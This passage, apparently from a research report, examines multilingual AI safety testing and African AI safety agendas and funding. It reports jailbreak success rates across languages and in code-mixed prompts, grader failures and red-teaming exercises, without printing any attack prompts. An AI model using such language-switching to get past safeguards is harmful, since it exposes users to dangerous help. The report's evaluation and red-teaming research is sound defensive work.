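The institutes wanted a mix of languages with plenty of digital text and languages with little, but they also needed native speakers, so the choice depended partly on who worked at the member institutes. Canada's institute covered Farsi and Cantonese, and judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts useless, such as one about copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

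The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, both of which anyone can download. The published results label them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which. A third language model graded each answer on whether it was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then graded the same answers, and where the two grades disagreed, the human grade was used.

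### Results by language

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. The rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of the rate in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five categories, especially outside English.

| Language | Human and automated graders disagreed | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | About half the answers to jailbreak attempts acceptable for at least one model |
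| Telugu | 15.0% | Some incoherent answers |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Warnings sometimes followed by harmful help |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Of 496 comparisons, 21 unacceptable only in Farsi, six in both Farsi and English |
| French | 8.3% | Over 90% acceptable apart from jailbreaking |
| Korean | 6.7% | Of 127 jailbreak attempts with different results, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Swahili | 5% or less | Up to 31 points between the two models; about half the answers to jailbreak attempts acceptable for at least one |
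| Cantonese | 5% or less | Unacceptable answers about as common as in English, but few answers fully in Cantonese |
| Malay | 5% or less | Models mixed in similar languages |
| English | 5% or less | Worse than other languages on privacy |

Kenya's institute wrote the Swahili analysis. Its annotators found that the models sometimes answered a Swahili question entirely in English, repeated the question or answered a different one. For example, in response to a question about what to do about a hacked tax account, a model gave instructions for viewing the account's transactions. In some cases a model refused outright in English but gave part of a dangerous answer in Swahili before refusing.

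An answer can count as safe and still be no use to the person who asked. In one part of the Japanese test, 62% of the answers from certain models were in English. A refusal in English might get full marks, but someone who reads only Japanese couldn't understand it.

Some answers were also safe only because the model had misunderstood the request. In one example from France's institute, the model avoided a forbidden subject by mistake. If such mistakes are common in a language, the language's safety score will be too high and could fall as models get better at the language. This matters for Swahili and Telugu, where Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless answers. Both models date from 2024, and today's models are far more fluent, so these figures are a poor guide to how a model would answer a Kenyan user now.

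The automated grader was often too lenient. People judged 111 of 800 Japanese answers on crime, privacy and intellectual property unacceptable, but the grader had accepted 59 of those. Usually the model had given a warning and then provided harmful help anyway. The Canadian team also found that the grader rejected a story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition when he had an Afghan name, but accepted it when he had a Western one.

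The low rate of disagreement in Swahili does not show that the grader understood the language. The Kenyan annotators described several mistakes, including a plain refusal that the grader failed to recognise. Human annotators could also see the grader's verdicts while they worked, which probably nudged them towards agreement. People were not very consistent either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they looked again. Only one person graded the Farsi answers.

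The network has since tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Kenya took part again, and the tests on leaks and fraud included Swahili, Hindi, Telugu and five other languages.

Kenya's work in the multilingual test looks a little like the Nairobi subcontractor's in the invented example, because Kenya checked translations and labelled answers to questions that other people had written. But Kenya is a full member of the network and published its own findings. Annotators from all the institutes discussed how to define safety and added a "not applicable" grade for answers that did not fit the original scheme. They could influence how harms were judged, but the datasets already determined most of what counted as a harm.

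### Low-resource and mixed-language text

The joint test used fairly formal text, mostly in one language at a time, but many people switch languages within a sentence and write to a chatbot as they would to a friend. The Canadian team acknowledged that its formal Farsi was quite unlike ordinary chat.

Models seem to be much worse at refusing harmful requests when people mix languages. According to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time in mixed-language versions, with rates above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The researchers, who work in India and the Netherlands, found similar weaknesses with messages that ordinary users had written, so the problem also affects people who aren't trying to defeat a model's protections.

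The same team built a set of 3,150 translated prompts in ten languages and tried it on openly available models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Unsafe answers were far more common in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

These gaps are much larger than the 10 to 15 points in the joint test, but the figures are hard to compare because the 69% comes from deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, while the joint test averaged over many ordinary requests. The researchers were also summarising their own earlier studies and proposing a fix. Even so, the joint test's worst results also came from jailbreaking, so both efforts found the same weakness.

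A company's chatbot may also be more or less safe than its underlying model, because companies often add separate filters. The Frontier Model Forum says nobody yet knows whether failures outside English come from the models, the filters or both. It advises companies to test the model and the finished product separately, which would show them what to fix.

Repairs need not be expensive. The mixed-language study reports that adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, improved safety in all ten languages without making the model less capable. Another repair recovered about 80% of the safety lost to mixed-language text. If that means 80% of the gap between 9% and 69%, roughly 21% of harmful requests would still succeed, more than twice the English rate.

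In a separate study of eight languages, the team found that factual corrections made to a model in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A company could therefore correct a dangerous medical error for English speakers while Tamil speakers still get the old answer.

### Translating a list and finding a new harm

All of these failure rates come from tests for harms that somebody had already listed, and translating a list cannot reveal a danger that its authors never thought of.

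Several Southern organisations launched a research network on trustworthy AI at an event in Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained there that some local languages express the English phrase "waters have broken" with words that literally mean "thrown away water". Waters breaking usually means that labour is near, but weeks before the due date it is an emergency. A chatbot that takes the local phrase literally might not tell a pregnant woman to go to a clinic.

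A test translated from English could easily miss this failure. The translator might put "waters have broken" into the local language word for word, and the model might recognise the odd phrase because it matches the English. The model would then pass the test but still not recognise the expression a woman would normally use.

But anyone writing an English safety test for a maternity chatbot would probably include a failure to recognise labour, or should. Local knowledge went beyond translation by supplying the right words for this danger, but it did not identify a new harm.

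At the same event, Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, gave a clearer example of a new harm. Chair warned that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality, presumably because a husband might mistake the voice for another man's. This could happen even if all the farming advice were correct and safe, so someone translating a list of dangerous answers would not find the problem. A woman who had to use the tool at home might think of it at once. Chair described it as a possibility, not a documented case, so the next step would be to ask women who use such tools.

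One way to tell the cases apart is to translate a finding back into English and check whether it is on the original list. A jailbreak that works in Korean would be on the list. The missed labour would probably be on it too, in different words, but the farming tool's voice would not.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, point out that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West. If a health test for AI models is written for Western users, it may therefore contain few of the questions that Indians ask about the disease, even if it is translated perfectly into Hindi.

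The grading rules can also miss harmful answers. In the joint test, a model strongly condemned the idea of denying girls an education when prompted in English. In Farsi, it said that girls could benefit from schooling and disagreed only mildly with the user. Both answers were acceptable under the rules, but the Canadian annotator thought that the Farsi one could reinforce sexism. When the Indian and Dutch team tested models on subjects such as migration, religion and corruption in 11 cultures, local annotators also found harmful answers that standard measures of toxic language had rated as safe.

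### Asking local speakers to find the harms

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gave local experts more freedom. On 5 November 2024 it brought together 54 experts in culture and languages from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. They red-teamed AI models, which means they tried to make the models misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) counts the event among the three largest public red-teaming exercises held on finished models by then.

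IMDA had already decided that the subject would be bias, in the form of stereotypes about social groups. According to its *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), IMDA then held online workshops where participants discussed possible kinds of bias and shortlisted those that mattered most in their countries. The shortlist included gender, geographical or national identity, and a combined category of race, religion and ethnicity.

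The experts worked in English and their regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists the four models as Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages. The experts wrote more than 1,000 prompts that drew out a harmful stereotype. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that more than 300 people from seven of the nine countries then took part online in December.

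The challenge is better evidence that local stereotypes exist in these models than of how often an ordinary user would see one. It produced a thousand successes, but a failure rate also depends on the number of attempts, and skilled people were trying hard to succeed. The challenge let people in Hanoi or Jakarta decide which stereotypes were worth looking for, but a regulator in Singapore had chosen the general subject, and bias was already a familiar topic to AI researchers.

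In the next edition, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI apps leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). On its page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore AISI summarises the findings as inconsistent security and inadequate protection in several languages. This edition included more countries than the previous one, but it tested for a more familiar harm that almost any existing list would include.

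Cohere, a Canadian AI company, tried to record which harms depend on local knowledge. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues had native speakers write harmful requests in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. The speakers marked each request as global if people in most places would recognise the harm, or local if only someone who knows the culture or history would understand it. For example, a reader in Madrid might not understand an insult that refers to a particular caste.

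The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has about 7,400 requests in nine categories, including hate speech, self-harm and harassment. The researchers used it to train a model to answer more safely in six of the languages, and report little loss in the model's general ability. Other developers can use the labels to check whether a model that handles global harms well also handles local ones. But the speakers had to work within the nine categories and write requests for a chatbot, so concerns about the voice of a farming tool had no obvious place in the dataset.

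### Masakhane

Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, gives participants more control than Singapore or Cohere did. Anyone can join online. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues describe how members built translation systems together. Experienced members shared ready-made code that newcomers could run on free cloud computers, so a translator or a student with no formal training in machine learning could build and test a system for their own language. The group produced benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and people checked the translations in about a third of them.

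Dozens of participants are named as authors of the paper, so members who gather the data get credit for the research. The first author listed is a mathematical symbol meaning "for all", which stands for the whole community. Newcomers can join without existing contacts, which they often needed in the British fund. However, open recruitment favours people with an internet connection and time to work unpaid.

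The Masakhane African Languages Hub has to be more selective. Chair said in Delhi that it was working on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. The choice of languages has a large effect on later safety work, because it is very hard to test a model's safety in a language without data. Ranking languages by number of speakers would reach the most people for the money, and would favour Swahili and Hausa. Ranking them by how little data exists would help the people whom companies are least likely to serve. A safety researcher might prefer to start with languages in which clinics or banks are already using chatbots.

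Masakhane mostly does work that makes safety research possible, rather than safety research itself. Someone has to collect Hausa text and train Hausa-speaking researchers before anyone can write a good safety test in Hausa. Masakhane's members have more say than the safety institutes over which questions to study, but less access to the companies that build frontier models.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

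India's government tried to involve those companies through the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which it announced at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* lists 11 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian firms Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two voluntary commitments. One is to share anonymised information about how people use AI, which governments could use to plan for changes in jobs and skills. The other is to strengthen tests of AI in different languages and contexts, especially in the Global South. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who presented them, gave no timetable, measure of success or means of enforcement, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*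 (2026).

The minister said that the language tests should ensure that AI "works effectively". That is a promise about performance, which a company could keep without testing for safety. An AI that is better at Hindi would help a patient who needs medical advice, but also a swindler writing fake bank messages. TIME noted that the commitments did not explicitly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks.

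The commitments are still an unusual case of a Southern government putting a topic on the agenda of the largest AI companies. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission told the Delhi event that a member of his team had led the talks. That official negotiated the subject directly with the companies' representatives.

The companies' most relevant publication since then is the July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the signatories. It cites the commitments, the institutes' joint test and Singapore's challenge. It acknowledges that translated tests can miss harms with no English equivalent, and recommends that native speakers write tests from scratch. It also recommends reporting results for each language instead of a single average, which can hide a bad score in Telugu behind good ones in French and German.

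This is sensible advice, but the brief contains no results for any company's models. It also covers only weapons and serious cyberattacks, for which companies would choose languages partly by how many people speak them and partly by where attackers are active. Southern partners with the right knowledge, such as a biologist in Nairobi, may have trouble joining this work even if a company invites them, because export controls can restrict who is allowed to see the test questions.

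Microsoft has gone further in health care, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and India's community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the health workers explained which terms people use, what stops them from getting information and how long they like answers to be. This comes much closer to finding what a list leaves out. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, the group launched in Delhi, also plans multilingual tests.

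Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities they consulted what changed. They also want independent researchers to be able to test models without legal threats, since companies that grant access can otherwise choose who tests them. They worry that the New Delhi promise could become a box-checking exercise. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant was blunter about commercial incentives, saying at the Delhi event that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

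### The efforts on the four tests

| Effort | Entry | Resources | Control | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' multilingual test | Partial: new languages, existing harms | Partial: staff time, including Kenya's | Weak: existing datasets largely fixed the harms | Pass: the institutes test frontier models, and used Swahili again |
| Singapore's 2024 challenge | Partial: local stereotypes within a familiar topic | Partial: a regulator organised it for a limited period | Partial: participants helped to choose the kinds of bias | Unclear: the industry cites it, but may not have changed its models |
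| Aya red-teaming | Partial: local harms within nine set categories | Partial: researchers' and native speakers' time | Partial: speakers wrote the requests, Cohere set the task | Partial: Cohere used the data in training experiments |
| Masakhane | Partial: new language research, little of it on safety | Pass: sustained work on African languages | Pass: African researchers lead and anyone can join | Unclear |
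| New Delhi commitments | Partial: multilingual testing, not clearly of safety | Unclear: no public sum or timetable | Partial: India's government led the talks | Promised; the industry has published advice |

None of these efforts clearly passes on entry, partly because the institutes and companies want to compare results across languages, which is easiest when the questions are the same. A prompt that a Kenyan midwife writes from scratch may have no equivalent in Korean.

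The institutes could keep most of the common set and let each member write a share of the rest. If Kenya's institute wrote 100 of the 699 prompts, it could first ask clinic staff, farmers and mobile-money users what worries them. The other institutes could then translate those prompts into English, French and Japanese and test whether models fail in those languages too.

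## African AI safety agendas and who funds them

To write its own test prompts, Kenya's institute would first need a view of which dangers matter most in Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) sets one out. Twenty-five people wrote the paper, seven of whom work at the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. Most of the others work at African universities and research groups. Five listed addresses in Europe or at Canada's IDRC.

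### An African list of risks

Segun and colleagues take AI safety to cover significant threats to people and the environment, which is broader than the definitions in most counts of safety papers. They sort the threats into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, three categories that they borrowed from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Sorted by the common list of harms instead, their risks look like this:

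| Harm | What the African agenda covers |
|---|---|
| Misuse for mass harm | Cyberattacks and armed groups' use of AI, but not biological weapons |
| Loss of control | Almost nothing on AI systems that act against their operators |
| Failures in particular languages | Moderation that missed hate speech in Ethiopia; new hierarchies if companies support only the most profitable languages |
| Errors in public services | Diagnostic tools that stop in power cuts; policing software from other countries |
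| Manipulation of information | Fake recordings and automated comments during elections |
| Labour harms | Lost call-centre and outsourcing jobs in Kenya and Ghana |
| Concentration of power | Dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies |
| Environmental cost | Water for data centres; electronic waste in Accra |

Government surveillance and the abuse of women don't fit any of these categories well, though both are prominent in the paper. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that governments will use facial recognition cameras against their critics. People also use AI to make fake intimate images of women, and target women in politics and journalism during elections. Both harms are familiar in AI ethics, but a general list of risks can easily leave them out.

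One heading in Segun and colleagues' paper includes "loss of control", but the text below it is about drones, mercenaries and extremists who might seize military technology. They cite an Anthropic study of AI agents as insider threats only to support a remark that today's kind of language model probably can't overcome its unreliability.

Some of the examples that Segun and colleagues give are weaker than others. OpenAI itself reported that someone had used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. But the paper's source for the claim that AI-altered audio and bots worsened ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election is a BBC article whose headline is about misinformation over academic qualifications. Other writers have since repeated the Kenyan example, relying on the paper.

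### What the 26.8% figure measures

According to the paper's summary, only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 19 subjects in 138 countries. Its researchers counted a country as active if they found any government framework, government action or work by non-state groups, and 11 of the 41 African countries qualified.

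Some of this evidence is weaker than the word "concrete" suggests. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of evidence, but its government framework was part of a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy and more research. A country could also count because of one non-state project, even if its government had done nothing.

The figure is also out of date. The researchers collected their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed South Africa's draft policy framework and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, both from 2024. In September 2025, the Global Center, which produces the Index, began collecting evidence for a second edition.

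### Five proposals

Segun and colleagues want African governments, funders and universities to:

1. base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to economic and social harm
2. set up an African AI Safety Institute
3. teach the public about AI and its risks
4. build an early-warning system for AI-generated fakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
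5. hold an African Union forum on AI safety and security every year for at least ten years

The institute would test African AI models and try to obtain enough computing power to test frontier models too. That would be difficult, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The paper gives no budget for any of the five proposals.

The early-warning system is the most original idea and also the riskiest. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories in languages such as Oromo and Kiswahili, and might help prevent violence. But a government that does not tolerate opposition could use the same system to find its critics, and Segun and colleagues do not say who would control it.

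### What African governments emphasise

Researchers' priorities may differ from those of their governments. In their July essay *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined how African governments talk about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated each country's documents on tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and also rated the strategies on how detailed their plans were.

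All 13 national strategies put a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety was high in two, medium or medium-high in five and low in six. Where governments discussed risks, they mostly discussed "proximate" ones, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms, rather than "structural" ones, which include concentration of power, weaker democratic control and advanced systems with harmful goals.

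Morocco was the only country with a high safety rating for both its strategy and its public statements, and the only one whose statements did not put a high emphasis on development. Nigeria's strategy also rated high on safety, but its statements rated only medium. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high and its statements low, so a strategy can be a poor guide to what politicians say in public.

Iluobe and Selvan write that Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. They quote nothing from the Moroccan documents, and their safety rating can't confirm the claim because it also counts attention to ethics and governance in general. Segun and colleagues describe a report by Morocco's human rights council that promotes "Human Rights by Design". A country could earn a high rating with documents like that without mentioning loss of control.

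The essay reports that Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of technology platforms as problems. Both are close to the essay's definition of structural risk, so its conclusion that existing policies seem to give structural risks no attention goes too far. The narrower claim that African governments rarely discuss advanced AI systems with harmful goals is more convincing.

Iluobe and Selvan give several reasons for the pattern. Governments short of money for health and electricity may see AI safety as a luxury. Disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, while it is hard to know what a ministry in Lusaka should do about power-seeking AI. Large technology companies also influence governments' priorities.

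The essay comes partly from people who worry about severe risks. "Cause prioritisation" is a term from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed a lot of money to AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan thank people they met at one of its conferences in London.

### Money from development agencies and foundations

Rachel Adams of the Global Center and Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town (UCT), who helped write the agenda, now lead the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened at UCT on 28 September 2025. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists its funders as Canada's IDRC and Britain's Foreign Office, through their joint AI for Development programme. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* confirms this and describes the Hub as the programme's twelfth laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa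 and the first to focus on policy and governance.

Neither IDRC's announcement nor the British one gives a sum for the Hub. For comparison, IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* lists a grant for another African laboratory of 1,977,900 Canadian dollars over four years, or roughly US$350,000 a year.

Julius (2025) reports in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* that, at the launch, Shock called existential risks important but said that researchers had paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and jobs in Africa. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a major project under way on AI harms to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to build a register of harms.

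The same two donors also funded the African agenda paper and the Global Index, and one of the paper's authors works for IDRC. The donors therefore funded a paper that recommended an African safety institute, and then a safety hub that two of the paper's authors lead. African researchers may have persuaded the donors to support their agenda, or the donors and researchers may already have agreed. Adams was also a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). A fairly small group of people has therefore produced much of what looks like separate evidence of African priorities.

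The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder independent of the carmaker, supports a more conventional North-South partnership. Media Rights Agenda's *University of Bremen Leads Collaboration with MRA, 2 Other CSOs* reports a grant of €1,873,314. The project runs from 2026 to 2030 and aims to develop a pan-African approach to AI governance that protects human rights and counters "digital colonialism", according to ZeMKI, the Bremen research centre that leads it.

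The partners are Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria, the Media Foundation for West Africa in Ghana and the Association for Progressive Communications, headquartered in Johannesburg. A law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi is an associated partner, and the project has a 20-member advisory board from African and global organisations. But the leader, Dennis Redeker, works in Bremen, where the partners held their first project meeting in June 2026, and the money comes from a fellowship scheme for researchers. A project against digital colonialism with a German leader is easy to criticise, and it would be fair to ask the KFPE's old question of who originally proposed the project.

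### Money from people worried about catastrophe

The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains and employs young African researchers. Some of its funding comes from donors mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends a $369,000 grant to ILINA from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, and $210,000 of that had been paid in advance. The grant is for general support, so ILINA can choose how to use it.

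The grant is only about 1% of the $34.3 million in that round. But it is larger than the round's $289,000 for MATS, the American training programme, and close to a year's funding for the IDRC laboratory.

The fund's separate "fairness" track provided $79,000 of ILINA's grant, so some of the support came from evaluators who were not looking for work on catastrophe. Two of the track's three evaluators, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, had argued for a broader definition of AI safety.

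ILINA described its work more narrowly in *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a funding request on Manifund, a website for charitable grants. The fellowship offers recent African graduates mentored research on "AI and global catastrophic risk". ILINA wanted to raise its stipends to $12,000 each, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere, and Manifund approved the request.

The topics that ILINA offers its fellows are more varied than that description suggests. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven:

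- AI policy in African countries
- the effect of European AI law on the Global South
- legal protection for whistleblowers in AI safety
- tests for misuse, from biological hazards to censorship and health care
- ways that frontier AI could cause harm in Southern settings
- the law and regulation of AI agents
- legal responsibility for large-scale harm

### Do topics follow the money?

A simple comparison suggests that funders influence which risks African AI safety groups study. The Hub and ILINA are both in Africa, but the Hub uses development money to study abuse of women and girls. ILINA is funded by people worried about catastrophe and studies how the law should treat whistleblowers who warn of unlikely disasters.

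The Global Center is a better comparison, because the organisation stays the same while the funder changes. Canadian and British aid supports its work on human rights and gender. It prepared a white paper on cloud policy with Google, which sells cloud services, and studied generative AI and development problems with the Gates Foundation. Shock is another example, as both the leader of the Hub and one of the Cape Town affiliates in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, which is quite different from studying election disinformation in Kenya.

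Location also seems to matter. Three of ILINA's seven topics are explicitly about Africa or the Global South. In 2024 ILINA published a critique of the African Union's AI strategy. Segun and colleagues cite this critique when they complain that the strategy offers little on detecting misinformation. Donors worried about catastrophe therefore supported a group whose work informed Segun and colleagues' agenda, which is mostly about other harms.

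Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* describes a new group that planned to look for its first funders at an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026. The group's main project would examine whether public services in six African countries are ready to govern AI safely. A development agency could easily have commissioned this project, but the group chose the subject before it had any funders.

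In this small sample, the kind of harm researchers study seems to vary with their funder, and the setting they study it in seems to vary with their location. This doesn't show that funders cause researchers to choose particular harms, because Tallinn's fund may have picked a group that was already interested in catastrophe.

The Hub and ILINA are also less separate than their funding suggests. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, co-wrote the African agenda. Gathoni Ireri has posts at both ILINA and the Cape Town initiative that hosts the Hub, according to Tech Policy Press. Ireri, Abungu, Shock and others wrote a 2026 paper on whether Africa needs its own safety tests, a subject that would suit either group of donors. According to Iluobe and Selvan, the paper shows that tests from elsewhere do not transfer reliably to places with weak infrastructure, limited state capacity and many languages.

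### Imported agenda or independent judgement?

Some people would see ILINA's work on catastrophic risk as an import. Its donors are foreign, and its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge with a Harvard degree. CSER's *Cecil Abungu* also lists him as an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. ILINA tells donors that its people go on to join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations. A law graduate in Nairobi might choose to work on AI catastrophe rather than land rights mainly because it offers a $12,000 stipend and a career. A Northern network would then be setting the questions, which would be close to Kreimer's subordinate integration.

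A Kenyan researcher can conclude from the evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. If people lost control of a powerful system built in California, Kenya would be at risk too. In a 2024 paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu and colleagues argued that poorer countries should pay attention to this technology. Segun and colleagues cite the paper for the point that AI risks may be more severe where people have fewer resources to cope with them. Abungu has also studied traditional African thought about the long-term future, which is not a standard topic for AI safety researchers in California.

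Foreign money and education don't show that a belief is borrowed. If funding were enough to show this, the British academics who took up development problems when the GCRF offered grants would have had an imported agenda too. The Hub might also have one. At its launch, a British official named technology-enabled violence against women as a problem to confront, and the Hub's early work is on that subject. African women may well consider it urgent, and the learning circles let some of them say so, but the topic also suits the donor.

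What researchers do with a subject is better evidence about the import theory than who pays them. The theory would look strong if ILINA's fellows only repeated Northern arguments about catastrophe with African examples. But its topic on harm in Southern settings requires them to work out how frontier AI could cause damage there that would not otherwise occur. For example, a cyberattack that a rich country could contain might stop mobile payments in a country where few people have another way to pay. If fellows find dangers that Northern researchers have missed, or conclude that some of the usual scenarios don't apply, they will have exercised their own judgement. On present evidence, ILINA seems to share its donors' broad concern but choose many of its own questions.

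### The African work on the four tests

| Test | African agenda and Hub | ILINA | Volkswagen Foundation project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Partial: surveillance and abuse of women, familiar in AI ethics but not in most safety research | Partial: known severe risks in new settings | Too early: work began in 2026 |
| Resources | Pass: a multi-year grant from two donors | Pass, but a small share of the fund's round | Pass: almost €1.9 million over four years |
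| Control | Partial: African researchers wrote the agenda and lead the Hub, within a donors' programme | Partial: ILINA lists its own topics, but foreign donors decide whether to support it | Unclear: African partners, German leader |
| Uptake | Unclear | Unclear | Too early |

None of the three has yet clearly changed what companies or safety institutes test. The Hub may have the most direct route to influencing those tests. Emily Middleton, the British official who spoke at its launch, came from the science ministry, which also housed the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*, the Hub will develop tools for detecting risks in several African languages. If those tools work, the Institute could try them on the frontier models it already examines.

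## Three AI research agendas written with Southern partners

The African safety agenda covers one continent, but between July 2025 and February 2026 three other groups set out research priorities for much of the Global South. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a British research programme with partners in Africa, Asia and South America, published *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025). AI4GS's *AI for the Global South* lists 12 research questions from a meeting at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI announced five projects at its launch in Delhi and has since planned a report.

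| | RAi UK | AI for the Global South | Global South Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | A British research programme | MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi campus of IIT Delhi, an Indian university | Five founding organisations, most of them Southern |
| Money | UKRI, the British public funder | Microsoft sponsored the meeting | Unclear |
| Participants | Teams from six funded projects; 26 people attended the workshop | 44 named contributors | 15 member organisations |
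| Choice of questions | Workshop participants proposed them | Group discussions, then a vote | Unclear |
| Output | 13 areas for further work | 12 questions for the next ten years | Five projects and a planned report |

### RAi UK: questions from projects already under way

UKRI, which had led the partnership work of the Global Challenges Research Fund, gave RAi UK £35 million. By July 2025, RAi UK had put more than £17 million of it into projects. Six of those projects supplied most of the material for the report, so the discussion started from subjects that already had British funding.

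One of the projects, working in India, South Africa and Kenya, builds speech technology for languages that have no written form. Another helps small businesses in Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe use generative AI responsibly. A third develops tools that recognise images and sounds even where electricity and internet connections are unreliable. Its researchers take these tools to workshops in India and Britain, where local people work out what they could be used for, so the communities have a real choice about uses, but only after someone else has chosen the technology.

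The workshop's most distinctive ideas concern hardware. Participants wanted research on import duties and on repairs, because sending a broken machine back to another country is impractical and fixing it locally can void the warranty. A British computer scientist might easily overlook these problems, but they mostly concern cost and dependence, and only sometimes safety. Much of the report is about how poorer countries could benefit from AI, not how AI might harm them. The topic closest to ordinary safety research is wrong answers from language models, which small organisations may lack the expertise to correct.

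RAi UK reports disagreements within the South. Some African customers of the small businesses preferred foreign language models, while others rejected Western technology as neocolonial. Policymakers worried about AI replacing jobs, but innovators did not. The report also warns that foreign researchers usually reach a community through local organisations, which may have no interest in challenging its hierarchies. A partnership can therefore transfer some control to the South without giving any to the people most likely to be harmed.

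Seventeen of the 22 named authors work at British universities or the Foreign Office. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance is one of the few at a Southern organisation.

### Twelve questions from Abu Dhabi

AI for the Global South had a more open procedure. For three days in December 2025, participants heard talks on technology, users and society. They then joined groups in their own areas of expertise to propose questions, moved into mixed groups to refine them, and voted on a final list. Shortened, the questions concern:

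1. preparing young people for a world with AI
2. national and international institutions
3. a research network across the South
4. faster ways to measure AI's effects
5. cheap AI under local control
6. communities' control over their data
7. designing and testing AI with communities
8. access in more languages and dialects, including by speech
9. AI for decisions about food, water, energy, climate and health
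10. protection for informal workers
11. AI's effects on identity, relationships and politics
12. ways to resist harmful AI

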